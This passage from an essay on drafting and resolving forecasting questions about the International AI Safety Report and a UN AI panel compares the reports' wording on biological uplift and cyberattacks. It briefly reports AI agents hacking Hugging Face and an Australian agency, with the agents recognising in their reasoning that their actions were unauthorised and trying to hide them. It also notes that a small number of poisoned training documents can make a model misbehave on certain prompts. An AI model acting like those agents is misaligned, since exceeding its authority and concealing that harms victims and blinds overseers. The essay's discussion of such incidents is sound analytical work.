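The forewords are even less useful for settling a question. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio described the report's origins, thanked contributors and mentioned progress in programming and scientific reasoning. In 2026 he explained the new scope and new forecasts. Ministers also wrote forewords to both editions, so "the foreword" doesn't necessarily mean the chair's.

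The opinion piece contains real findings, but it is a joint article, and it differs from the update it accompanied in ways that could change how a question resolves. According to the update, OpenAI could not rule out help for *novices*, but in the opinion piece Bengio and colleagues wrote "actors", which also covers experts and governments. They also wrote that the report has the "backing" of 30 countries, which is a stronger claim than the disclaimers allow.

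Press offices introduce further changes. Thirty countries and three international bodies nominated the advisory panel, which made up about a third of the report's 96 experts. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, from Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, says they nominated all 96. In its release on the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that underground marketplaces sell AI tools that "lower the skill threshold for attacks". A resolver might take that as a finding of uplift for novice hackers and miss the caveats in the cyber section.

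That leaves the executive summary, the only candidate that covers both subjects properly. But it is a statement by the whole team. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the experts, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

### The chair's responsibility and his own views

If "the chair's" statement means any text Bengio is responsible for, the rule doesn't help the resolver choose between the executive summary and the body text, because he has ultimate responsibility for the whole report. If it means his personal opinion, the resolver would be relying on something other than the report the question named, because the disclaimers separate the report from the views of the individuals behind it.

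In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, whereas the report makes no policy recommendations. He also leads the scientific work at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. None of this shows that he slants the report, but a resolver looking for "the chair's view" will find many statements from outside the report, some of them advocacy.

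At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, a journalist asked whether a scientific panel should give governments advice. Bengio replied that he and many colleagues take part in policy debates elsewhere, but that gathering evidence should stay separate from discussing what people want. "When they mix, the truth gets distorted," he said, according to the UN transcript. By that reasoning, forecasters shouldn't use his public remarks to settle what the evidence shows.

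### The other report Bengio co-chairs

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), launched at that briefing, could easily be mistaken for the latest "chair's statement". Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told reporters that the 40 experts who wrote it took about a month and a half and that its figures run through May. It therefore covers about six months that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report could not.

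| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developers "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
| Attackers' use of AI | "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | Documented cases of criminals using AI "to assist in cyberattacks" |
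| Autonomy | AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously" (of cyberattacks) | Models "autonomously discovered many previously unknown software vulnerabilities" |
| Attackers or defenders | "remains uncertain" | Names no winner; the outcome depends partly on defenders adopting AI |

On biology, the United Nations panel's wording is closer to the January 2025 edition, which described lowered barriers, than to the 2026 headline about companies. The panel put the sentence in a list of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", although the sentence begins "Studies show". So a question on whether the panel *concluded* that AI lowers the threshold could resolve either way. The panel gave no reference for the sentence, so readers can't check which studies it meant.

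The sentence also covers only attackers who don't work for a state. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military subjects, so the members treated the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as out of scope. The panel's silence therefore isn't evidence either way on a question about government weapons programmes.

The extra months matter most for the cyber material. In a box on Anthropic's Mythos model, the panel described flaws that AI had found in widely used software during a few weeks of testing. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The best AI score on a test of reproducing known flaws in real programs rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

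These are discoveries of vulnerabilities, not complete attacks, so they don't directly contradict "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Neither the executive summary nor the cyber box has a verdict on complete attacks. The panel relied partly on Anthropic's own announcement for the box, a weakness shared by much of the evidence in the 2026 edition. In the box, the panel also understated the increase in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, calling it a "1,000% surge" when a rise from between 20 and 30 fixes to 423 is at least 1,300%.

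A forecaster could treat the panel as a second opinion only to a limited extent. Its members cited the 2026 edition for several points, including the evidence dilemma. Besides Bengio, at least four of them (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) had contributed to the January 2025 edition. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

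The co-chairs' remarks at the launch briefing went further than the report. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to accept every finding. Bengio said that "companies are worried about bio-risks", which is a claim about companies' views. The same question could get a more alarming answer from the briefing than from the report, even though the same people were responsible for both.

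Another reason spoken remarks are a poor source is that the United Nations transcript is automatic and unofficial, doesn't label the speakers, and at one point gives Bengio's name as "Joshua Ben-Joah". It is too unreliable to settle a bet about exact wording.

News reports also tend to merge claims. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, attributed to the panel a warning that there are no guarantees AI won't cause catastrophic harm. In its executive summary, the panel made two separate claims: that there is no scientific guarantee AI agents will follow instructions, and that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

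The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans briefs on particular subjects, and its next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. If a question relies on "the chair's latest statement" and doesn't exclude these texts, any of them could be used instead of the International AI Safety Report.

### The pinned passage

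A fourth rule, to let a pinned passage decide, avoids most of these problems. The question writer pins a passage by naming its edition and layer in the question's text before forecasting begins. The writer can't quote a future edition but can still name the passage's location, for example "the key information box of the section on biological and chemical risks in the next full edition".

Pinning also works for questions about change. The writer quotes a sentence from the 2026 edition and asks whether the same box in the next edition will still contain that claim. Forecasters can see the starting point, and the resolver has two short passages to compare.

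The strongest argument for this rule is that the writer makes the choice before anyone knows whom it will help. If a resolver chooses between "mixed" and "substantially more" after publication, the losing side will suspect a motive, perhaps unfairly, but it can't easily make that charge about a choice made a year earlier.

One drawback of the rule is that the layer a question depends on may disappear, as the chair's note and the key findings did between the two full editions. A question based on "the key findings of the 2026 edition" could not have been resolved. The writer therefore needs a fallback, such as the executive summary, and an instruction to void the question if that is missing too.

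A question pinned to a particular sentence also inherits any errors in it, as would happen with the executive summary's sentence on the 77% result. A question writer can reduce this risk by allowing corrections for a short period, perhaps 30 days after publication, and ignoring later ones. This gives the team time to fix an obvious mistake and keeps most of the finality that makes economic markets work.

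A careless or partisan question writer can bias the question by choosing which layer decides it. Someone who expects the next summary line to make a stronger claim than its body text, as in October 2025, could specify the summary line to make yes more likely. But forecasters can at least see that choice and adjust for it, which they can't do if the resolver chooses later.

The last drawback is that a resolver bound to the 2026 key information box on cyberattacks would have to ignore the more careful sentence on autonomy in the body text. The result would be clear, but people would learn less from it about what the experts thought than from the whole section.

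Even when a question specifies the passage that decides it, the question writer should save a copy of the document on the day it appears. The writer should also name the language version that counts, because a translation may not preserve the difference between "could" and "can". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, offers its executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French.

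### What forecasting platforms do

Forecasting platforms have often met these problems and haven't settled on one answer. Metaculus, where people forecast for points, lets staff change a resolution if they find it was wrong given the information available at the time. Its guidance also describes a compromise, in which staff resolve a question on initial results and resolve it again if the final results differ. Election questions are the usual example, since forecasters want a quick answer but the first call is occasionally wrong.

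Metaculus staff resolve a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear to support an answer, and "annul" it when the question itself is defective. A question that depends on a chair's summary would be a good candidate for annulment, because the facts are clear enough but the summary doesn't exist.

Kalshi's terms are stricter about revisions than Metaculus's guidance, probably because changing a result is much harder once people have been paid. On Metaculus, the staff only have to recalculate scores.

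Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, attaches written rules to each market. Many of these rules name an official source, a "consensus of credible reporting", or both. If traders dispute a result, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote on it. Two disputes show what can go wrong.

The first market was about Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024. Its rules gave official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also mentioned credible reporting. The electoral authority declared that Nicolás Maduro had won. The opposition published tally sheets that pointed to a clear victory for Edmundo González, and many outside observers found them convincing. The market resolved in favour of González. That may well have been right about the votes, but traders who had relied on the word "primary" had reason to complain, because the rules didn't make clear what would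 happen if the two sources disagreed.

The other dispute was about one undefined word. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. After a long argument about what counts as a suit, the market still resolved no. "Uplift" and "meaningful" are at least as vague as "suit", and people can't check visually whether they apply.

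A question that names "the International AI Safety Report" without specifying a layer has both weaknesses, because the report's passages can conflict and its key terms are loose. Platforms also sometimes change their rules, so a careful writer puts the important provisions in the question itself instead of relying on the platform's general guidance.

### Matching the rule to the question

The first-statement rule suits questions about the next publication, such as whether the third edition will again name neither attackers nor defenders as the winners. The event happens only once, so settling the question quickly has no downside. The question writer still has to specify whether a short update counts as the next publication.

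The latest-statement rule is better for questions about where expert opinion will stand on a certain date. It needs three additions: an earlier conclusion still counts if later statements don't address the topic, passing mentions don't count, and conclusions stop counting once they are too old. Someone who runs the same question every year will probably prefer this rule, because each result reflects the newest assessment.

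The chair's own words should decide only questions about Bengio himself, such as whether he will publicly call for a new pause before a given date. Such a question should specify whether interviews, joint articles and remarks for the United Nations panel count.

The pinned passage is the safest choice for any question that depends on particular wording or on which people have staked money. Most questions about this report are of that kind, because the answer often depends only on the difference between "could assist" and "could meaningfully help".

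## Writing the question and resolving it: worked cases

A resolver with a pinned passage knows where to look, but still has to decide how to read a phrase such as "could not exclude the possibility" and what to do if the next edition is late. A question writer can settle most of these points in advance by testing the draft question on earlier editions.

### The steps in order

1. Choose one claim. "AI helps novices and experts make biological or chemical weapons" contains four claims, and a text may support only some of them.
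2. Name the actor, the baseline and the degree of help. Bengio noted in January 2025 that some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, others mean people with a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and some don't define the word.
3. Pin the edition and the layer, using the title and the date on the series' own website. News stories are a poor guide to what is new. An article in a Kenyan newspaper, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, describes the 2026 edition as "released at Daystar University", which a resolver could mistake for the launch of a new edition.
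4. List the similar sources that don't count. According to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*, the United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs has to report every year on AI's capabilities, risks and impacts. That description fits the International AI Safety Report almost as well.
5. Decide how to treat caveats, silence, delay, corrections and cancellation.
6. Save the text on the day it appears, along with its checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report changed its own press release within two days, so a link alone isn't a reliable record.
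7. Have two people code the text separately before they compare answers.

The fifth step takes the most thought. Some caveats are about whether AI helps at all, such as the 2026 edition's remark that larger studies are needed to confirm the results. Others are about whether the help would matter, such as the remark that weapons are hard to produce for material reasons. If a question is about whether AI helps, only the first kind of caveat should be able to prevent a yes.

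When an edition doesn't address a point, the resolution depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether the next edition *will state* something, the answer is no. If it is about the series' view as of a certain date, the conclusion from an earlier edition should normally stand.

A delay should void the question. If a late edition counted as a no, a forecaster could score well by knowing the summit calendar without knowing anything about AI. Cancellation should also void the question, unless the team itself describes a successor as the next edition. The 30-day window suggested earlier is enough for corrections.

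### Coding a passage

Coding means assigning a passage to one of a few categories, which the question writer has defined beforehand. Four are enough here:

- Stated: the writers make the claim in their own voice.
- Denied: they reject the claim, or write that no case is known.
- Left open: they discuss the claim without deciding. "Could not rule out" and "some experts argue" belong here.
- Silent: they don't address it.

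A question of the form "Does the edition state this?" resolves yes if the edition states the claim, and no if it denies the claim or leaves it open. If the passage doesn't address the claim, the resolver follows the silence clause.

Each coder writes down a category, the sentence that decided it and a reason, and sends all three to a third person before seeing the other coder's answer, because people who talk before answering tend to converge on the first view they hear. If the coders disagree, the third person chooses between their written reasons. Nobody involved should have a forecast on the question.

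The question writer can also test the categories on old texts before the question opens. Suppose two coders read 20 passages, and each marks 14 as left open and 6 as stated. They agree on 16, or 80%, but two people assigning the categories at random in those proportions would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is too low for a question that people will bet on, so the writer should find the words that caused the four disagreements and define them.

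### Does AI give novices meaningful help beyond the internet?

The full question is whether the 2026 edition states that AI gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, beyond what they could get from the internet. A clear yes needs a passage that names novices, compares AI with the internet, describes the help as meaningful and asserts that the help exists. Bengio and colleagues wrote several passages that come close:

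| Passage in the 2026 edition | Novices? | Compared with the internet? | Meaningful? | Asserted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key developments | Yes | No | Yes | No: "could not rule out" |
| Executive summary | Yes | No | No | No: "could not exclude" |
| Body text on finding information | Yes | Yes | Unclear: "faster" | Yes |
| Body text on Anthropic's trial | Not named | Yes | Yes: "substantial" | Yes, for proxy tasks |
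| Body text, list of updates | Not named | Yes | Yes: "substantially more" | Partly: studies "suggest" it |

None of the five passages clearly meets all four conditions. A strict coder would therefore answer no for each of them.

Someone arguing for yes would combine passages. In its body text, the International AI Safety Report states that AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches alone. A little later it describes substantial help in a trial, then immediately mentions an "additional" study of novices, which hints that the trial was about novices too. This reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the people who got substantial help were the novices the question is about. The report also describes an "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables people with little knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a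 firm yes.

The January 2025 edition has the same split. In the body text, Bengio wrote that the evidence suggests AI increases the risk by "helping novices" to create or access existing weapons. In the same section's key information box, he wrote that how useful the models are to novices in practice "remains uncertain".

The answer to this question has depended more on which part of the report a resolver uses than on which edition. The key information box supports a no in both the 2025 and 2026 full editions, but a resolver can argue for yes from the body text of either. With only two full editions to compare, this pattern may not hold for the third, especially if it includes strong new trials.

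### Has AI carried out an end-to-end attack in the real world?

The text is much clearer here, and no part of it supports resolving the question as yes. In the key information box of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported". The body text is consistent with this, and the executive summary doesn't mention the subject.

But the evidence behind that "no" dates from before December 2025. Suppose a question closes on 31 December 2026 and is resolved using the latest statement in the series. If no new edition or update appears before then, the question will resolve "no", whatever AI agents did in 2026.

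Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, there is a case that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced at the United Nations in September. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency in June, the first known attack of its kind on a government agency. A resolver would still need to know whether a person helped the agent at any stage.

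A forecaster therefore has to separate the probability that an attack has happened from the probability that a new text will say it has. As an illustration, suppose she is 80% sure that an AI system has already carried out an attack that fits the definition. She also thinks a new text on the subject has a 15% chance of appearing before the end of the year and, if it appears, a 50% chance of stating that such an attack has happened. Her forecast should be 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, not something near 80%.

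The next full edition should be a better test. Both previous editions came out within about two months of their evidence cut-offs, so an edition published in early 2027 could cover the summer's incidents. A question writer who wants to know how the experts judge those incidents should base the question on that edition and keep it open well into 2027.

The writers' chapter is about malicious use, so it is still unclear whether they would count an attack that no person intended. On 21 September the United Nations panel published a brief on the Hugging Face case. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports that the panel described the agents' own conduct as malicious, because the agents had identified their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning and had tried to hide them. If the next edition's writers adopt that view, the question could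 resolve yes without a human attacker.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Every text that addresses this question leaves it open. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues called it a "critical research question".

That correctly resolves a yes-or-no question as no, but people who see only "Do attackers gain more? No" will probably conclude that defenders are ahead. The question should therefore have three possible answers: attackers, defenders, and undecided. Undecided applies if the report discusses the balance without naming a winner.

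The choice of which part of the report to resolve from also needs care. The 2026 executive summary and body text both discuss whether attackers or defenders benefit more, but the key information box in the cyber section doesn't. A question resolved from that box would need a fallback rule in case the box doesn't cover the topic.

The November 2025 update does not address whether attackers or defenders gain more from using AI, but a resolver looking for the latest statement could mistake one passage for a finding that attackers are winning. That passage is about attacks on AI models. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, on some evidence, getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when it receives certain prompts.

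The tense of the question can also change its meaning. The 2026 executive summary is about who "will benefit more", while The Standard reported that there isn't yet enough data to establish who *has* benefited more. Someone could reasonably think attackers have gained more so far but defenders will gain more in the end.

### The results in a grid

The first table gives the code for each layer. "Arguable" means that two careful coders could disagree.

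| Text and layer | Meaningful help for novices | End-to-end attack | Attackers gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, chair's note | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| January 2025, executive summary | Silent on novices | Silent | Left open |
| January 2025, topic sections | Left open in the box, arguably stated in the body | Denied | Left open |
| October 2025, key information | Arguably stated ("uplifting") | Silent | Left open |
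| October 2025, body text | Left open | Arguably denied | Left open |
| November 2025 update | Left open, in a background sentence | Silent | Silent |
| 2026, key developments | Left open | Silent | Silent |
| 2026, executive summary | Left open | Silent | Left open |
| 2026, key information | Left open | Denied | Silent |
| 2026, body text | Arguably stated | Denied | Left open |

The second table applies the resolution rules, assuming that all three questions opened on 1 January 2025 and close on 31 December 2026, and that no further text appears before they close.

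| Rule | Meaningful help for novices | End-to-end attack | Attackers gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement (January 2025 edition) | No from the box, arguably yes from the body | No | Undecided |
| Latest statement (2026 edition) | No from the summaries, arguably yes from the body | No | Undecided |
| Chair's note only | Void | Void | Void |
| Anything the chair says in public | Arguably yes | Arguably yes | Arguably attackers |
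| Pinned to the 2026 key information box, then the executive summary | No | No | Undecided |

Only the rule that counts any public remark by the chair could change the answers to both cyber questions. On the day the 2026 edition came out, Transformer published an interview in which Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. A trader who had bet on attackers would certainly cite that interview, even though the edition itself does not state whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

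Bengio's remarks on the Hugging Face case could cause a similar dispute. According to ABC Color, he said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all been present together in a real system this summer. He was speaking as co-chair of the United Nations panel about how people could lose control of AI. In the Transformer interview, he made some comments explicitly as a researcher and not as the report's chair. A rule that relies on "the chair" has to specify which of these roles counts.

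### How much of a forecast is about the resolver

An unclear question makes even a well-informed forecast less accurate. By the Brier score, a 70% forecast has an error of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. If the question's wording could support either answer, the forecaster's score depends only on which one the resolver chooses.

Suppose that a future edition could be read in three ways, with these illustrative chances:

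| Reading | Chance that the resolver applies it | Chance of yes under it | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Key information box | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Body text | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

The best forecast is 59%. Its expected squared error is 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.242, the lowest possible without knowing which reading the resolver will choose.

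If the question specified the reading in advance, forecasters would say 80%, 30% or 50%, depending on the reading. Their expected squared error would be 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.193. This is 0.049, or about a fifth, lower than the original error. The difference comes from uncertainty about which reading the resolver will use, and a better question would remove it.

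The other four-fifths is uncertainty about what the edition will contain. That depends partly on events, such as whether a new trial shows a large effect, and partly on how the writers choose to describe them.

Much more of the uncertainty is about the resolver when the text has already been published. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a resolver will combine passages of the 2026 edition and answer yes to the novice question, she should forecast 40%. All of her uncertainty is about the resolver, because nobody expects the wording to change.

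### A bad question and its rewrite

Here is an invented question of a common kind, which opens on 1 January 2026 and closes on 31 December:

> Will the International AI Safety Report confirm in 2026 that AI can help terrorists make bioweapons?

The question's wording leaves room for traders to disagree about how it resolves. One trader says yes, quoting the line in the 2026 edition about "substantially more" help than the internet gives. Another says no, because the executive summary only describes what companies could not exclude, which is not the same as confirming it. A third points out that the relevant passages don't mention terrorists. A fourth cites the United Nations report from July, which many people associate with Bengio, and its phrase about AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold".

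All but the fourth have a point; the fourth is using the wrong report. The question doesn't define "confirm", "help" or "terrorists", or specify which part of the report counts, so a resolver could justify either answer with a sentence from the report.

This rewrite asks about the next full edition:

> Will the next full edition of the International AI Safety Report state, in its key information box on biological risks, that AI gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon beyond what the internet gives? "Next full edition" means the first full edition that the team chaired by Yoshua Bengio publishes after the edition of 3 February 2026. A renamed report counts if the team calls it the next edition. Key Updates, extended summaries, press releases, articles, interviews and publications of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI do not count. The question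 resolves yes if the writers state in the box, in their own voice, that current AI systems give or can give such help, on weapons work or on a proxy task. They must describe the help as meaningful, substantial or significant, or use an equivalent word, and state that it exceeds what the recipients would get from the internet alone. The recipients must be people with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant field, or people the writers call novices or non-experts. These points may be spread over several sentences if the sentences are clearly about the same people and the same kind of task. Statements that AI "could", "may" or "might" give such help, or that nobody can rule it out, do not count. A statement that studies "suggest" such help counts unless the writers also describe the evidence for it in the box as mixed, uncertain or unconfirmed. Caveats about other obstacles, such as obtaining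 materials, make no difference. If the writers leave the matter open in the box or do not mention it, the question resolves no. If the edition has no such box, the executive summary decides under the same conditions. The question is void if the edition has neither, if no full edition appears by 31 December 2027, or if the team ends the series before then. The English version decides, including only corrections that the team publishes within 30 days of the edition. The question writer saves the text on the day of publication and again after 30 days. Two people with no forecast on the question then code the box separately, and a third settles any disagreement from their written reasons.

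This is long, and most forecasters will read only the first paragraph, which is acceptable as long as that paragraph doesn't mislead them. The rest is for the few cases in which the answer is close.

The rewritten question resolves to a clear no on both old editions, including on the passages that would have divided traders. The January 2025 box does not qualify because Bengio called the practical utility for novices uncertain. Nor does the 2026 box, because the companies said only that they could not rule out meaningful help.

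A forecast of about 15% seems reasonable for the next edition. The answer was no for two full editions, the reviewing process favours wording that sceptics can accept, and the trial with 153 novices found no large effect. The main reason not to go lower is that the models in that trial are now more than a year old.

### When the report is the wrong source

Some questions need a different source, however carefully the writer drafts them. The warning signs are fairly easy to spot:

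- The question is about an event, such as an attack, and the report would only describe it months later.
- The answer depends on a number that the writers don't give, such as the size of the effect in Anthropic's trial.
- The writers took the fact from a source that the question could name directly. A question about DARPA's contest should use DARPA's corrected results.
- Governments or companies probably hold the decisive evidence in secret.
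- The writers would probably use the same words whether the answer was yes or no.

The last sign is the most serious, as the question about attackers and defenders shows. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that attackers gain more than defenders. Suppose also that the report would name no winner 90% of the time if that is true, and 95% of the time if it isn't. When the next edition again names no winner, her probability should fall only to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%. The question would resolve without dispute, but she would have learned almost nothing about which side gains more.

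A good remedy is to pair the question about the report with one about the world. For biology, the second question can use a trial:

> This question is about the first randomised trial published in 2027 that compares at least 100 novices, some with AI and the internet and some with the internet alone, on laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. What will be the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's on the main outcome? The question resolves as "AI helps" if the ratio's whole 95% interval is above 1, "no doubling" if the interval includes 1 but stays below 2, and "inconclusive" otherwise. It is void if nobody publishes such a trial.

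The "inconclusive" option is important because small trials often can't distinguish between no effect and a large one. A main result with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which Hong and colleagues found for their five tasks together, would be inconclusive. The problem is worst when few people succeed. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%. It would need about 200 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, the gap they found in growing cells.

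For cyberattacks, the second question can use incident reports:

> During 2027, will an AI system carry out every stage of an attack on a real organisation's computers, from finding a way in to taking data or causing damage, without a person directing or correcting it during the attack? The attack counts whether or not anyone intended it, but not if the organisation agreed to it. The victim, a government agency or an outside investigator must confirm these facts in a public report by 30 June 2028. The AI developer's own account is not enough.

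The question gives separate dates for the attack and the report because victims and governments can take months to disclose what happened. The Australian case took place in June and became public in September, so a question that closed in August would have missed it. The date of an attack can also be ambiguous. ABC Color places the Hugging Face episode between May and July, although the break-in happened in July.

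If the incident question resolves yes and a question about the report resolves no, either the report does not yet cover the incidents or its writers judged them by a different definition. The evidence cut-off usually shows which explanation to check first. If an incident happened after the cut-off, the writers could not have considered it.
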